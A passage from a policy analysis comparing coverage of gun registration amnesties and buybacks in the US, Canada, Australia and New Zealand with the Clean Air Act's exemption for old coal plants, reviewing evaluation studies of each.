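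Owners who missed the deadline have had no later chance to register their weapons. These weapons are contraband, and the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General notes that owners must forfeit them or surrender them to ATF. The 1968 law allows further amnesties of up to 90 days each, but ATF has refused requests for another, mainly because it could jeopardize investigations and prosecutions. Shea argues in *Small Arms Review* that this leaves many otherwise innocent people in legal jeopardy.

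Refusing to repeat the amnesty avoids rewarding people who wait for the next one. But someone who finds an unregistered machine gun in a grandfather's trunk can then only give it up or keep it secretly.

### Grandfathered machine guns and magazines

In May 1986 Congress banned civilians from owning machine guns made after that month, but let them keep and sell the ones already registered. This exemption was easy to enforce because each exempt gun had a record and a serial number. The supply has stayed at roughly 176,000 guns since then, and an M16 rifle that cost around $1,000 before the ban now sells for $30,000 or more. Owners who trusted the government enough to register their machine guns in 1968 therefore ended up with valuable assets, while identical guns that had been hidden were contraband.

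The federal assault-weapons ban of 1994 prohibited, for ten years, the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons with military features and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. Weapons and magazines made before the ban were exempt, and the ban did not require owners to register them. Christopher Koper and colleagues, who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department, estimated that Americans already owned more than 1.5 million of the banned weapons and about 25 million guns with large magazines.

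The exempt stock also grew. Gun makers sharply raised production while Congress debated the bill, and prices rose by half or more before falling back. Importers could still bring in magazines made abroad before the ban. Koper and colleagues counted nearly 5 million such imports between 1995 and 2000, and ATF had approved tens of millions more for import. Old magazines had no serial numbers, and the law presumed that an unmarked magazine was exempt.

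Koper and colleagues found that the banned weapons became less common among guns used in crime in the cities they studied, but the use of large magazines did not clearly decline. They attributed this to the huge stock of exempt magazines and to imports. The ban might have worked better if Congress had exempted only magazines already in the United States.

### Registration in three US states and under the pistol-brace rule

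New York's SAFE Act of January 2013 banned new sales of assault weapons and required existing owners to register theirs with the state police. The law defines an assault weapon as a gun with a detachable magazine and at least one military feature, such as a flash suppressor or folding stock, according to Hudson Valley One's *Massive noncompliance with SAFE Act* (2016). The police released the totals in June 2015, after a court ordered them to. Only 23,847 people had registered guns, 44,485 in total.

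The usual estimate of the stock is 1 million, but sources disagree about whether that counts guns or owners. The Trace's *Why the low turnout for New York's assault weapons registry* (2015) reports a gun trade association's estimate that as many as 1 million New Yorkers owned covered weapons. A *Daily News* article, excerpted in *Low registration stats suggest low compliance* (2015) by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm (NRA-ILA), attributes an estimate of nearly 1 million guns to law enforcement experts. Registered owners had almost two guns each, so 1 million owners would imply nearly 2 million guns. The coverage rate is about 4% if there were 1 million guns and about 2% if there were 1 million owners.

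*SAFE Act under assault* (NRA-ILA, 2015) excerpts another newspaper article, in which a gun advocate estimated that New York had 2 million to 4 million assault weapons and 6 million gun owners. Six million owners would be about four in ten adults in the state, which is hard to believe.

Connecticut passed a similar law in April 2013. Its residents registered about 50,000 guns, although the state has only a fifth of New York's population. Dan Haar, a columnist at the *Hartford Courant*, wrote in early 2014 that the number left unregistered was well above 50,000 and perhaps as high as 350,000. If he was right, the coverage rate was well below 50% and perhaps as low as 12%.

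A January 2023 Illinois law gave owners of newly banned guns until January 1, 2024, to report them to the state police. By then about 29,000 people had reported some 69,000 guns. Critics pointed out that these people made up only 1.2% of the state's 2.4 million licensed gun owners, though most license holders may not own a gun the law covers. If one in ten owned one, about 12% of the people required to report had done so.

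In 2023, the federal government tried to register pistols fitted with a stabilizing brace, an attachment that many owners use as a shoulder stock. ATF decided that many of these guns were legally short-barreled rifles. Owners had until May 31 to register them, without paying the usual $200 tax, and ATF received about 255,000 applications. The agency had estimated that there were at least 3 million braced guns, while the Congressional Research Service cited unofficial estimates of 10 million to 40 million braces.

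Instead of registering, owners could comply with the brace rule by removing the brace or fitting a longer barrel, and nobody counted how many did. Others may have waited to see whether the rule would survive. A federal appeals court found in August 2023 that it was probably unlawful, and a judge in Texas vacated it in June 2024. By then, the owners who registered had already filed paperwork reporting themselves, which those who waited never had to do.

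### National registers in Canada and New Zealand

Canada's Firearms Act of 1995 required owners to register ordinary rifles and shotguns as well as the handguns that the government already tracked. By the mid-2000s the register held about 7 million guns, or about 70% of the Small Arms Survey's 2007 estimate of 9.95 million. A government survey in 2000 implied a stock of about 8 million, which would put coverage at almost 90%. That survey could have undercounted guns if owners who planned to avoid registration also hid their guns from interviewers.

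Parliament abolished the long-gun register in 2012, despite its high coverage, and ordered the destruction of its records. The government had expected the register to cost taxpayers C$2 million after fees, but in 2002 the auditor general reported that the whole firearms program, including licensing, would cost more than C$1 billion by 2005. A second audit in 2006 found that the agency running the program didn't know how many of its records were wrong or incomplete.

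New Zealand dropped most gun registration in 1983, when its records were unreliable, and has since reintroduced it. A police study found mistakes in 66% of the old entries, although *Firearm registration laws not hitting system's intended targets*, an opinion piece in the Otago Daily Times, puts the error rate at "more than 30%". According to evidence quoted by the New Zealand Deerstalkers' Association, police told an official inquiry in 1996 that universal registration does little good unless someone checks every owner's guns every two or three years. Checking today's 218,000 license holders every three years would take about 73,000 checks a year.

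New Zealand's current register opened in June 2023, after a mass shooting in Christchurch in 2019. Registration is free, and license holders have five years to complete it, but some events, such as buying or selling a gun, bring the deadline forward. Close to 10% of license holders had registered by January 2024, according to RNZ's *100,000 guns put on Firearms Registry* (2024). By August 31, 2026, 153,311 of 218,271 license holders (70%) had registered 715,982 guns, according to the Firearms Safety Authority's *Firearms Public Dashboard* (2026).

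The share of guns registered is lower than the share of owners, at 45% of Okur's estimate of the stock, or 56% if 1% of guns disappear each year. Some of the unregistered guns belong to people without a license, who can't lawfully register them. The number of licenses has fallen by about 30,000 since October 2018, when the Christchurch Royal Commission of Inquiry counted 248,764, and some former holders may have kept their guns.

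New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026) projects that the register will contain 1.1 million guns by the mid-2028 deadline. This assumes that the remaining license holders own about five guns each, like the people who had registered by June 2026. But between June 22 and August 31, the register gained 15,196 people and 32,547 guns, or about two guns per person. If that continues, the final total will be about 855,000. Ten weeks is a short period, but it makes sense that people who often buy and sell guns registered first and own more of them.

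| Program | Guns declared | Estimated stock | Coverage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US amnesty, 1968 | more than 50,000 | unknown | unknown |
| New York, to June 2015 | 44,485 | 1 million to 4 million | 1% to 4% |
| Connecticut, to early 2014 | about 50,000 | well above 100,000, perhaps 400,000 | well below 50%, perhaps 12% |
| Illinois, to January 2024 | about 69,000 | unknown | unknown |
| US pistol-brace rule, 2023 | about 255,000 | 3 million to 40 million | 0.6% to 9% |
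| Canada, mid-2000s | about 7 million | 8 million to 10 million | 70% to 90% |
| New Zealand, August 2026 | 715,982 | 1.27 million to 1.58 million | 45% to 56% |

### Why owners did not register

Fees explain very little of the low coverage. Registration was free in New Zealand and under the brace rule, yet coverage was roughly half in the first case and below 10% in the second. Inconvenience may matter more. New Zealand's Firearms Safety Authority has admitted that its online system is "a bit clunky".

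Overestimates of the stock explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it in New York. The state would have to have had only about 89,000 covered guns for half of them to be on the register, and that is less than a tenth of the usual estimate. Some owners may also have made their guns legal by removing the military features, or sold them out of state. Those guns would count as unregistered in the coverage rate even though their owners had complied.

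News stories rarely feature owners who didn't know about the rules, so it is hard to tell how many there were. Ignorance is least plausible in New Zealand, where the regulator has every license holder's address. Many people probably missed the 30-day amnesty of 1968 because they never heard of it. New York's law was widely publicized, and at least some owners knowingly ignored it. Joseph Fuller of Cohoes said in GBH's *Flouting the law* (2015) that he owned at least one covered gun and saw no need to register it, and that his friends had told him not to bother.

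The same story describes critics who see registration as the first step toward confiscation. This fear proved wrong for the machine guns registered in 1968, but in 2020 Canada banned AR-15 rifles, which owners had been legally required to register. A promise not to confiscate registered guns is hard to believe because a later government can break it.

Some owners worry more about criminals than about the government. In the forum thread *Firearms Safety Authority firearms data public information*, a New Zealand hunter wrote in 2024 that thieves could use leaked records to find guns to steal. A gun owners' group reported in Scoop's *Firearm Registry Is An "Expensive Illusion" Of Safety* that trust in the police to protect the data scored 1.3 out of 10 in its annual survey. The group opposes the register, so its respondents are unlikely to be typical. However, police recorded 492 privacy breaches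 in the year to July 2024, up from 281 a year earlier.

New Zealand has responded by moving firearms regulation from the police to an independent regulator, which took over on September 23, 2026. The minister responsible, Nicole McKee, said in the New Zealand Government's *New firearms system takes effect* (2026) that people are more likely to comply when they trust the regulator. Registrations over the next year or so will give some evidence on whether she is right, although the approaching deadline would probably increase them anyway.

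Weak detection is the explanation that best fits the differences between programs. In New York, the police had no list of who owned covered guns. PolitiFact's *Most SAFE Act arrests have been New York City* reports a state legislator's complaint that some counties had seen only one arrest under the SAFE Act. An owner who never sold the gun or took it to a public range ran almost no risk of being caught. Canada and New Zealand license all gun owners, so officials know whom to ask, and an owner who refuses can lose the right to have any guns. Distrust and weak detection also reinforce each other in the declaration condition, since distrust makes declaring less attractive and weak detection makes hiding less risky.

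This comparison is only suggestive, because Canada and New Zealand registered ordinary hunting guns, while the American programs singled out guns whose owners were especially likely to object. Illinois also licenses gun owners, but dozens of its sheriffs said publicly that they would not enforce the law, and few guns were declared. This suggests that a list of owners doesn't help much if the police won't use it.

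Even a regulator that knows every gun owner must rely on them to report how many guns they have. New Zealand's registered owners list fewer than five guns each on average. Respondents to an earlier online survey of about 2,400 people, nearly all license holders, reported an average of about eight. Keen collectors may have been more likely to answer the survey, but some owners may also be registering only the guns that police could find out about.

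## Firearm buybacks: counts and before-and-after studies

Unlike registration, a buyback removes guns from their owners. In a voluntary buyback, a government or police force offers money for guns that people may lawfully keep. In a compulsory buyback, the law first makes possession illegal, and the payment compensates owners for surrendering their guns. A compulsory program can pay less than a gun is worth to its owner, because an owner who refuses would be keeping the gun illegally.

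### Australia, 1996–97

On April 28, 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, Australia's federal and state governments agreed to ban semi-automatic rifles and semi-automatic and pump-action shotguns, to license owners and register guns nationwide, and to buy back the banned guns during a 12-month amnesty. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997), owners surrendered about 640,000 guns for about A$304 million, an average of A$475 per gun. The federal government paid for the program by raising the Medicare levy, an income tax that helps fund health care, by 0.2 percentage points for one year.

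Some states had no licensing or registration system, so nobody knew how many banned guns existed. The states' estimates added up to about 1.5 million, which would make the coverage rate about 43%.

A telephone survey in mid-1997, with a quarter of the program still to run, gave more encouraging results. It implied that about 650,000 people had owned a banned gun when the program began and that 73% of them no longer did. But, as in other gun surveys, some owners may not have disclosed their guns. The survey also implied that about 500,000 people had disposed of a gun because of the new laws, though the states had collected only about 450,000 banned guns by then. Some respondents had probably given up lawful guns, and others may have exaggerated.

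The economist Andrew Leigh (2014), in *The Upsides of the Buyback*, writes that many people used the program to get rid of unwanted guns that they could have kept with a license, but the audit office describes all 640,000 guns as prohibited. If Leigh is right, the true coverage rate is below 43%.

Australia bought back nearly 70,000 handguns in 2003. In 2017 a three-month amnesty without payment brought in about 57,000 more guns, and a permanent amnesty began in 2021.

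### New Zealand, 2019

New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns after an attacker killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in March 2019. The buyback ran from June 20 to December 20. By February 2020, police had collected 61,332 newly banned guns or had gunsmiths modify them to comply, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020).

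Police estimates of the banned stock ranged from 54,910 to 240,000, mainly because nobody knew whether 5% or 20% of the country's guns were now illegal. The program collected more guns than the lowest estimate, so that estimate was too low. It may have collected anywhere from 26% to nearly 100% of the banned guns. Economists who reviewed the estimates for the police thought that even a large investment in better data would leave the estimates unreliable, partly because an owner could turn a lawful gun into a banned one by adding a larger magazine.

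New Zealand's Auditor-General found that the police had run the buyback well, but could not determine whether it was good value for money without knowing how many banned guns remained. Compensation was expected to reach about NZ$120 million. Administration would cost up to NZ$35 million, nearly double the budget, for a total of about NZ$2,500 per gun.

### Canada and Australia in 2026

Canada has banned many models of what it calls assault-style firearms since 2020. Individual owners could declare these guns for compensation from January 19 to March 31, 2026. They declared about 68,000, according to the Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026).

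paNOW's *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close* (2026) reports that the government had budgeted for 136,000 guns. Wilson (2026), in *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP*, a post for a gun owners' group that opposes the program, says that officials have also used targets of 151,000 and 155,000. The three figures would put the share declared at 44% to 50%. They are weak estimates of how many banned guns people owned, because Canada had destroyed its records of ordinary rifles and shotguns. Owners also declare guns before handing them in, and Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026) cites records showing that owners had surrendered 41% of the banned guns by October.

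Participation in the compensation program is voluntary, but owners who didn't declare their guns must still deactivate them at their own expense, export them or surrender them for nothing. The amnesty originally gave them until October 30, 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026). In June the government extended it until 90 days after the Supreme Court rules on the 2020 ban, a ruling the government expects in 2027. The extension came too late to explain the low number of declarations, but it gave the remaining owners a good reason to wait.

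Australia started another buyback after a gun attack on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in December 2025. New South Wales opened its program on November 2, 2026, and pays up to A$1,000 for guns above a new limit of four per owner, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). Owners surrendered 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to surrender another 8,946, Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) reports. The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026) had said that owners could surrender hundreds of thousands.

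One month is too short to judge the program, especially since only six police stations accepted guns at the start. A second phase in early 2027 will pay up to A$10,000 for more valuable guns, so their owners have a reason to wait. The Australian Capital Territory is the only other part of the country in the national program, and it has just 23,000 guns, according to CNA's *Australia's capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack* (2026).

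| Program | Guns | Estimated stock | Coverage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97 | about 640,000 surrendered | 1.5 million | 43% or less |
| New Zealand, 2019 | 61,332 collected or modified | 54,910 to 240,000 | 26% to nearly 100% |
| Canada, individuals, to March 2026 | about 68,000 declared | 136,000 to 155,000 (targets) | 44% to 50% |
| New South Wales, November 2026 | 1,949 surrendered | hundreds of thousands | under 1% |

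### Prices, parts and dealers' stock

Australia and New Zealand both based their buyback prices on what guns were worth just before the attacks. Australian officials used magazine advertisements, list prices and advice from retailers to value about 340 new and used models. A common price list was meant to stop owners from taking their guns to whichever state paid most.

New Zealand set a base price for each model and paid owners 95% of it for a gun in new or nearly new condition, 70% for a used one and 25% for one in poor condition. Assessors put 58% of the guns in the top category and 2% in the bottom one, which may reflect either well-kept guns or generous grading.

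The price list grew from 314 models to 454 during the program, which frustrated some owners. Most participants still seemed satisfied with their compensation. In a survey at collection events, 78% said it was fair, and about two-thirds of the Australian shooting association members who gave an opinion were satisfied with theirs. Neither result includes owners who did not take part.

Spare parts caused more trouble. Australia had no national price list for them, and one Tasmanian dealer claimed about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts, which the authorities paid. When New Zealand's advisers set prices, they took account of the risk that a gun's parts could be worth more separately than the assembled gun.

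Australia also paid dealers retail prices for their stock and compensated them for lost business, while New Zealand paid only what the stock had cost them, or made up the difference if a supplier gave a partial refund. New Zealand paid individuals closer to retail, so a dealer there could gain by passing off stock as a personal collection. Police tried to keep dealers out of the public collection events but failed at first, and about 20% of dealers handed in guns there as personal items. Police accepted the dealers' word that the guns were their own.

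Australia also paid for weapons that were already illegal. Federal officials told the states that they would cover the cost, overlooking a law that didn't allow it, and Parliament later had to change it. The audit office estimated that at least A$7.5 million went on such weapons and their parts. The Northern Territory paid about A$20,000 each for Second World War aircraft cannon, while Queensland paid about A$2,500 for the same type.

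South Australia and Western Australia accepted weapons of this kind without paying for them. New Zealand did the same nationally, offering immunity but no money for guns that were already illegal before the ban or whose owners had no license. About 9% of the guns it collected came in without compensation, so some people handed in guns for immunity alone.

### Owners the authorities could name

New Zealand police had records of one group of banned guns, military-style semi-automatics, whose owners had needed a special endorsement on their licenses. Police phoned these owners about the buyback. Of 15,037 such guns on record, owners had handed in 10,009 (67%) by February 2020, and another 4,211 were going through dealer claims, applications to keep them or special valuations. That left 817, or about 5%, for police to trace. Police could not say how many of the other banned guns were missing.

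The records clearly helped, though the comparison isn't perfect. People who had passed the extra checks for an endorsement may have been more law-abiding than other owners.

AI chips largely share this feature, since a few owners hold most of the computing power and many of them appear in sales records, though the advantage is smaller for resold chips. Large holders made a big difference in Canada's buyback, where businesses accounted for about 74,000 of the 142,000 guns recorded by June 2026, more than all individual owners combined.

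### Gun deaths after the Australian buyback

Removing guns doesn't necessarily reduce harm. Yasmin Catley, the New South Wales police minister, said she believed that none of the guns surrendered in 2026 would have been used in crime (Perez 2026, *None of them*). The program may still be useful, because lawfully owned guns can be used in attacks. The Christchurch attacker, for example, had a license and bought his guns legally. But collecting thousands of guns from careful owners may prevent very few deaths.

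Australia's gun death rate fell from 2.9 per 100,000 people in 1996 to 0.9 in 2016, according to InDaily's *Did government gun buybacks reduce the number of gun deaths in Australia?* (2017). But the rate was already falling before the buyback, which coincided with stricter licensing, registration and storage rules. None of the Australian studies can fully separate the buyback's effect from that of the other reforms.

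*Australia's 1996 gun law reforms* (Chapman, Alpers and colleagues, 2006) compared trends in deaths from 1979 to 1996 with those from 1997 to 2003. Gun deaths fell at least twice as fast after the reforms, and the study found no sign that people had switched to other methods. The faster decline was statistically significant for gun suicides but not for gun homicides. The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group, so anything else that changed around 1996 could be responsible for the faster decline.

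A follow-up by Chapman, Alpers and Jones (2016), with data through 2013, made this problem more obvious. Gun deaths fell by 3% a year before the reforms and 4.9% a year after them. But the trend in suicides and homicides without guns changed even more, from rising by 2.1% a year to falling by 1.4% a year. The researchers concluded that they couldn't attribute the drop in gun deaths to the reforms.

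The earlier trend alone could explain much of the drop. If the rate had kept falling by 3% a year from 2.9 in 1996, it would have reached about 1.6 by 2016, a fall roughly two-thirds as large as the actual one. The 1996 figure was also unusually high, because the Port Arthur deaths added about 0.2 to it.

Chapman and colleagues counted 13 mass shootings in Australia in the 18 years before the reforms and none in the following ten and a half years. At the old rate, there would have been about 7.6 in that time, and the chance of having none would have been about 1 in 2,000. This calculation assumes the shootings were independent, which is doubtful because some attackers imitate others. New Zealand also went more than a decade without a mass shooting after 1997, although it hadn't banned the same guns.

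In *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, Leigh and Neill (2010) compared Australian states, reasoning that if the buyback saved lives, deaths should have fallen most where people surrendered the most guns per person. They estimated that the buyback cut gun suicides by almost 80% and found no significant change in suicides by other means. The estimate for gun homicides was similar but much less precise.

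This design is better because it controls for changes that affected the whole country equally. But it relies on only eight states and territories, and a few deaths can greatly change the rate in the smallest. An 80% drop is surprisingly large for a program that removed about a fifth of Australia's guns. Part of the drop could be due to the other reforms, which changed the law more in some states than in others. Still, an old rifle in a closet could matter more for suicide than for crime, because a person in crisis may use whatever gun is in the house.

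Lee and Suardi (2010), in *The Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths*, found no evidence that the 1996 reforms had a large effect on gun homicides or suicides. They used death rates going back to 1915 and tested for sudden breaks at unknown dates, instead of assuming that any change happened in 1996.

Their approach avoids crediting the reforms with a change that started earlier, but it can easily miss a moderate or gradual effect. One would expect a gradual effect, because Australians handed in their guns over a year and the licensing rules took time to work. The buyback probably reduced gun suicides, though by much less than 80%. The evidence on ordinary homicides is too weak to support a conclusion either way.

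### Voluntary buybacks in American cities

In a typical American city buyback, police spend a day or a weekend exchanging cash or gift cards for guns, without asking where the guns came from.

Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson compared changes in crime and deaths after many gun buybacks with trends in places that hadn't held one. They found no evidence that buybacks reduced gun crime, gun homicides or gun suicides. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out a fall in gun crime of more than 1.3% in the following year. One weakness is that the crime data came from a voluntary police reporting system that many of the largest cities had not joined.

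The bigger limitation is the size of the programs. The United States has about 1.2 guns per person, so a city of 500,000 people might have 600,000 guns. A buyback that collected 1,000 of them would remove less than 0.2%. Even if gun crime fell in proportion, the study couldn't detect such a small change. The study is good evidence that small voluntary buybacks don't noticeably reduce violence, but it can't show what would happen if an American city removed a fifth of its guns, as Australia did.

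## Exempt power plants: statistical studies of the Clean Air Act

Gun registration and buybacks try to reach goods that people already own. In contrast, the Clean Air Act of 1970, the main US air pollution law, mostly left existing power plants to the states and set strict federal standards for new ones. The evidence on this exemption is unusually detailed because economists can follow individual coal boilers for decades, which nobody can do for guns.

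### Strict standards for new plants only

Most of the research concerns sulfur dioxide, a gas from burning coal that harms the lungs and causes acid rain. Under the 1970 law, a large boiler whose construction began after 1971 could emit at most 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. Owners could meet this limit by buying low-sulfur coal.

Amendments in 1977 added a much more expensive requirement for new boilers at power companies, which had to remove up to 90% of the sulfur dioxide their coal would otherwise release. In practice, this meant installing a scrubber to clean the exhaust gas. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites government estimates of $25 million to $150 million for a scrubber on a 100-megawatt boiler, plus $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run it.

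The amendments also created New Source Review, a permit process for new plants and for existing plants that made a "major modification". An old plant kept its exemption until it made such a change.

Lawmakers expected the exemption to be temporary because they thought coal plants lasted about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee predicted that most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018, according to Bialek and colleagues. This doesn't prove that the exemption kept them open, because lawmakers may have underestimated how long a boiler can last.

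### The dispute over routine maintenance

In 1975 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that routine maintenance, repair and replacement did not count as modifications. Replacing one worn tube is clearly routine, but a company that keeps replacing parts can eventually rebuild the whole boiler. By the early 1980s, power companies could refurbish an old plant well enough to keep it in regular operation. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air* describes this as more advantageous than building a new plant with pollution controls.

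By the late 1980s, for example, some of Duke Energy's exempt plants had deteriorated so much that they were often or always out of service. Between 1988 and 2000 the company replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, spending several times what the generating units had originally cost.

The EPA rarely challenged such projects before the late 1990s. One exception came in 1988, when it ruled that Wisconsin Electric's plan to overhaul several coal units was not routine. A court agreed in 1990. On November 3, 1999, the Justice Department filed seven lawsuits against power companies in the Midwest and South, and the EPA issued an order against the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality and Electricity* (2000).

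The cases covered work done up to 20 years earlier. According to Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, the government wanted the plants to install modern controls or shut down, and sought penalties of up to $27,500 per day for each violation, or about $10 million a year. The companies said the EPA had redefined ordinary repairs as major modifications, while the EPA said it was applying the existing rule.

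Some of the companies' complaints were reasonable. In 2000 Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a design that would use less fuel and break down less often. An EPA official ruled that the replacement was a major modification, and the company eventually agreed not to run the plant at higher levels than before.

In 2003 the EPA tried to settle the question with a rule that treated work as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the plant's capital cost in a year. Under that rule, an owner could have spent the price of a whole plant in five years without losing the exemption. A court blocked the rule before it took effect and struck it down in 2006, according to the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The following year, when the trigger had existed for 30 years, the Supreme Court ruled against Duke. In a law journal article, Rabinowitsh welcomed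 the decision because it ensured that New Source Review applies to old plants that significantly increase their annual emissions.

### Did exempt plants last longer?

Early studies compared places with stricter and looser rules. Maloney and Brady (1988) found that power companies replaced plants more slowly in the 1970s where sulfur limits were tighter. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) jointly estimated the links among plant age, regulation and emissions using data from 1969 to 1983, and likewise found that regulation made the stock of plants older.

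Bialek and colleagues point out that both studies measured strictness by how much each state's air quality agency spent. This is a weak measure because a state with many old, dirty plants has good reason to spend more on regulating them, so spending and the number of old plants could be correlated even if the exemption had no effect.

Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues, in *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival*, used a more direct measure, the gap between emission limits for new and existing plants. They studied coal-fired units in 31 countries from 1962 to 2012 with survival analysis, which estimates how a unit's chance of closing depends on its circumstances. Units retired significantly later where the gap was larger. Comparing countries has a weakness, because those with generous exemptions may also protect coal plants in other ways.

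The best estimate for the United States comes from *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2022 paper. It compares exempt boilers with those subject to New Source Review and controls for other sulfur rules, including state limits from a new dataset. The exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and increased its operation by about 1,150 hours a year.

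These figures imply that 4% of boilers would retire each year without the exemption and 1.6% with it. After ten years, about 66 out of 100 boilers would still be running without the exemption, and about 85 with it.

The comparison isn't perfect, because exempt boilers are older and use older technology. According to the 2022 draft, this should make the estimated effect too small, since older boilers would normally close sooner.

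Bushnell and Wolfram's 2006 draft gives more mixed evidence. New plants needed stricter controls in counties that violated federal air quality standards, which gave owners there more reason to keep old plants running. But units in counties that violated the ozone standard were about three times as likely to retire as similar units elsewhere. The difference was smaller in states where many other counties also violated the standard, possibly because owners there had fewer cheap places to build a replacement. Bushnell and Wolfram called their retirement evidence "intriguing, but not conclusive".

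### Effects on investment and emissions

An owner who fears losing an exemption may also neglect the plant. Bushnell and Wolfram tested this by comparing coal plants without scrubbers to plants that already had them and so had little to lose. In the 2006 draft, which covers 329 plants from 1988 to 2004, one estimate was that the plants without scrubbers cut capital spending by 6.1% relative to the others during the enforcement drive of 1998 to 2002. The effect was not statistically significant in simpler versions of the calculation.

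The published version, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012), concludes that enforcement reduced investment at vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on other inputs or on emissions. The data in the draft ruled out even a 1% loss of fuel efficiency. The industry's claim that New Source Review was the greatest barrier to efficiency at existing plants looks considerably exaggerated.

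Keohane, Mansur and Voynov (2007), in *Averting Regulatory Enforcement*, found by contrast that plants cut their emissions when a lawsuit became likely. Owners may have hoped to avoid a suit by polluting less. A comparison of plants with and without scrubbers could miss this effect.

*Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel 2010) studies the 1970 standards with a model of boiler owners' decisions. Each year, an owner chooses whether to replace the boiler, whether the replacement burns coal, whether to add a scrubber or buy cleaner coal, and how much to run the boiler. Heutel fitted the model to about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. At the start of that period, 87% of the boilers were exempt.

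Heutel simulated ending the exemption in 1985. In the simulation, owners scrapped 350 more boilers in the first year, and by 1995 sulfur dioxide emissions were 60% lower than with the exemption. Heutel also simulated keeping the exemption but making the standard for new boilers 10% stricter. Fewer owners replaced old boilers, as Gruenspecht's model of car scrappage predicts. Emissions still fell by 10% because the replacements that the stricter standard prevented would have burned coal.

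The size of these effects depends on the model's cost estimates. Heutel estimates that a scrubber costs about one-thirtieth as much as a new coal boiler, whereas Bushnell and Wolfram say it can cost as much as 30% of the cost of a plant. The model may therefore understate the difficulty of cleaning up old boilers.

The studies agree more than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. The exemption almost certainly caused more pollution than a standard for every plant would have. There is much less evidence that strict standards for new plants caused more pollution than having no standards would have. Nelson and colleagues found that the added age of plants did not significantly affect total emissions, and Heutel's second simulation suggests a similar conclusion.

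Bialek-Gregory and colleagues estimate that the extra sulfur dioxide from the exemption caused up to $2.5 billion in damage a year. This figure is less reliable than their estimates of plant retirement and operating hours because it is very sensitive to changes in the analysis. The 2022 draft put the damage in 1998 at $65 billion.

### The case for exempting existing plants

Defenders of the exemption argued that governments should not change the rules for plants already built (Hsu 2006, *What's Old Is New*). A company that built a lawful plant in 1965 could not have planned for a scrubber, and would have fewer years to use one than the owner of a new plant. Ignoring interest, a $60 million scrubber costs $2 million a year at a plant with 30 years left, but $12 million a year at a plant with five.

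Congress also had a political reason to exempt existing plants. *Air Pollution Regulation Grandfathering*, an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that exempting old equipment spreads out the cost of compliance and so limits opposition. The owners, workers and customers of existing plants can lobby Congress, while unbuilt plants have few defenders.

Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke reply in their book *Struggling for Air* that the exemption was a "tragic flaw" with lasting consequences for public health. In a 2016 summary for The Regulatory Review, *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, they write that the exemption hampered the EPA for more than four decades by sparing old coal plants from federal limits on some of the most common and harmful pollutants.

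The plants' long lives weaken the fairness argument. An owner who expected to run a plant for 30 years under the old rules had a fair claim to those 30 years, but hardly any claim to another 20. Hsu adds that an exemption becomes a valuable asset, so owners have a reason to lobby to keep it.

The political argument for the exemption is harder to answer, because if Congress could not have passed a law that covered every plant, the alternative might have been no federal standard even for new plants. An exemption with a fixed end date would have kept much of the political benefit and made the arguments about maintenance less important, although owners would surely have asked Congress to extend it.

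### How sulfur trading reached old plants

In 1990 Congress created a market in sulfur dioxide allowances to charge old plants for pollution without forcing them to install scrubbers. Each allowance permitted one ton of emissions. The program covered more than 100 of the dirtiest units starting in 1995 and most of the others starting in 2000, whatever their age.

An owner could install a scrubber, switch to cleaner coal, run the plant less or buy allowances. Allowance prices ranged from almost nothing to $860 a ton, so covering the emissions of a boiler that emitted 10,000 tons a year could cost up to $8.6 million. Owners received some allowances for free, based on how much fuel their plants had burned from 1985 to 1987. They kept receiving these even after a plant closed, so the free allowances gave them no reason to keep it open.

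The allowance market reduced old plants' advantage but did not remove it. A new coal plant needed a permit and a scrubber as well as allowances, while an old plant needed only allowances. In a later regional program, allowances cost $1 to $5, which gave old plants very little reason to cut emissions. State sulfur limits also narrowed the gap. Bialek and colleagues found in their 2022 draft that the exemption had weaker effects where those limits were strict.

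### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Recent changes to New Source Review mainly concern when construction can start. In 2025 the EPA issued guidance that companies could begin work before they have a permit, provided the work does not involve building the polluting equipment itself (Mondaq, *EPA clarifies its interpretation of what constitutes begin actual construction*). In May 2026 the agency proposed adding this to its regulations (EPA, *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program*). Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026) lists data centers among the projects that could benefit, and notes that the proposal would not change the substantive requirements for equipment that emits pollution.

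In July the EPA also proposed new standards for public participation in permits for smaller sources and released guidance on offsetting emissions, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026).

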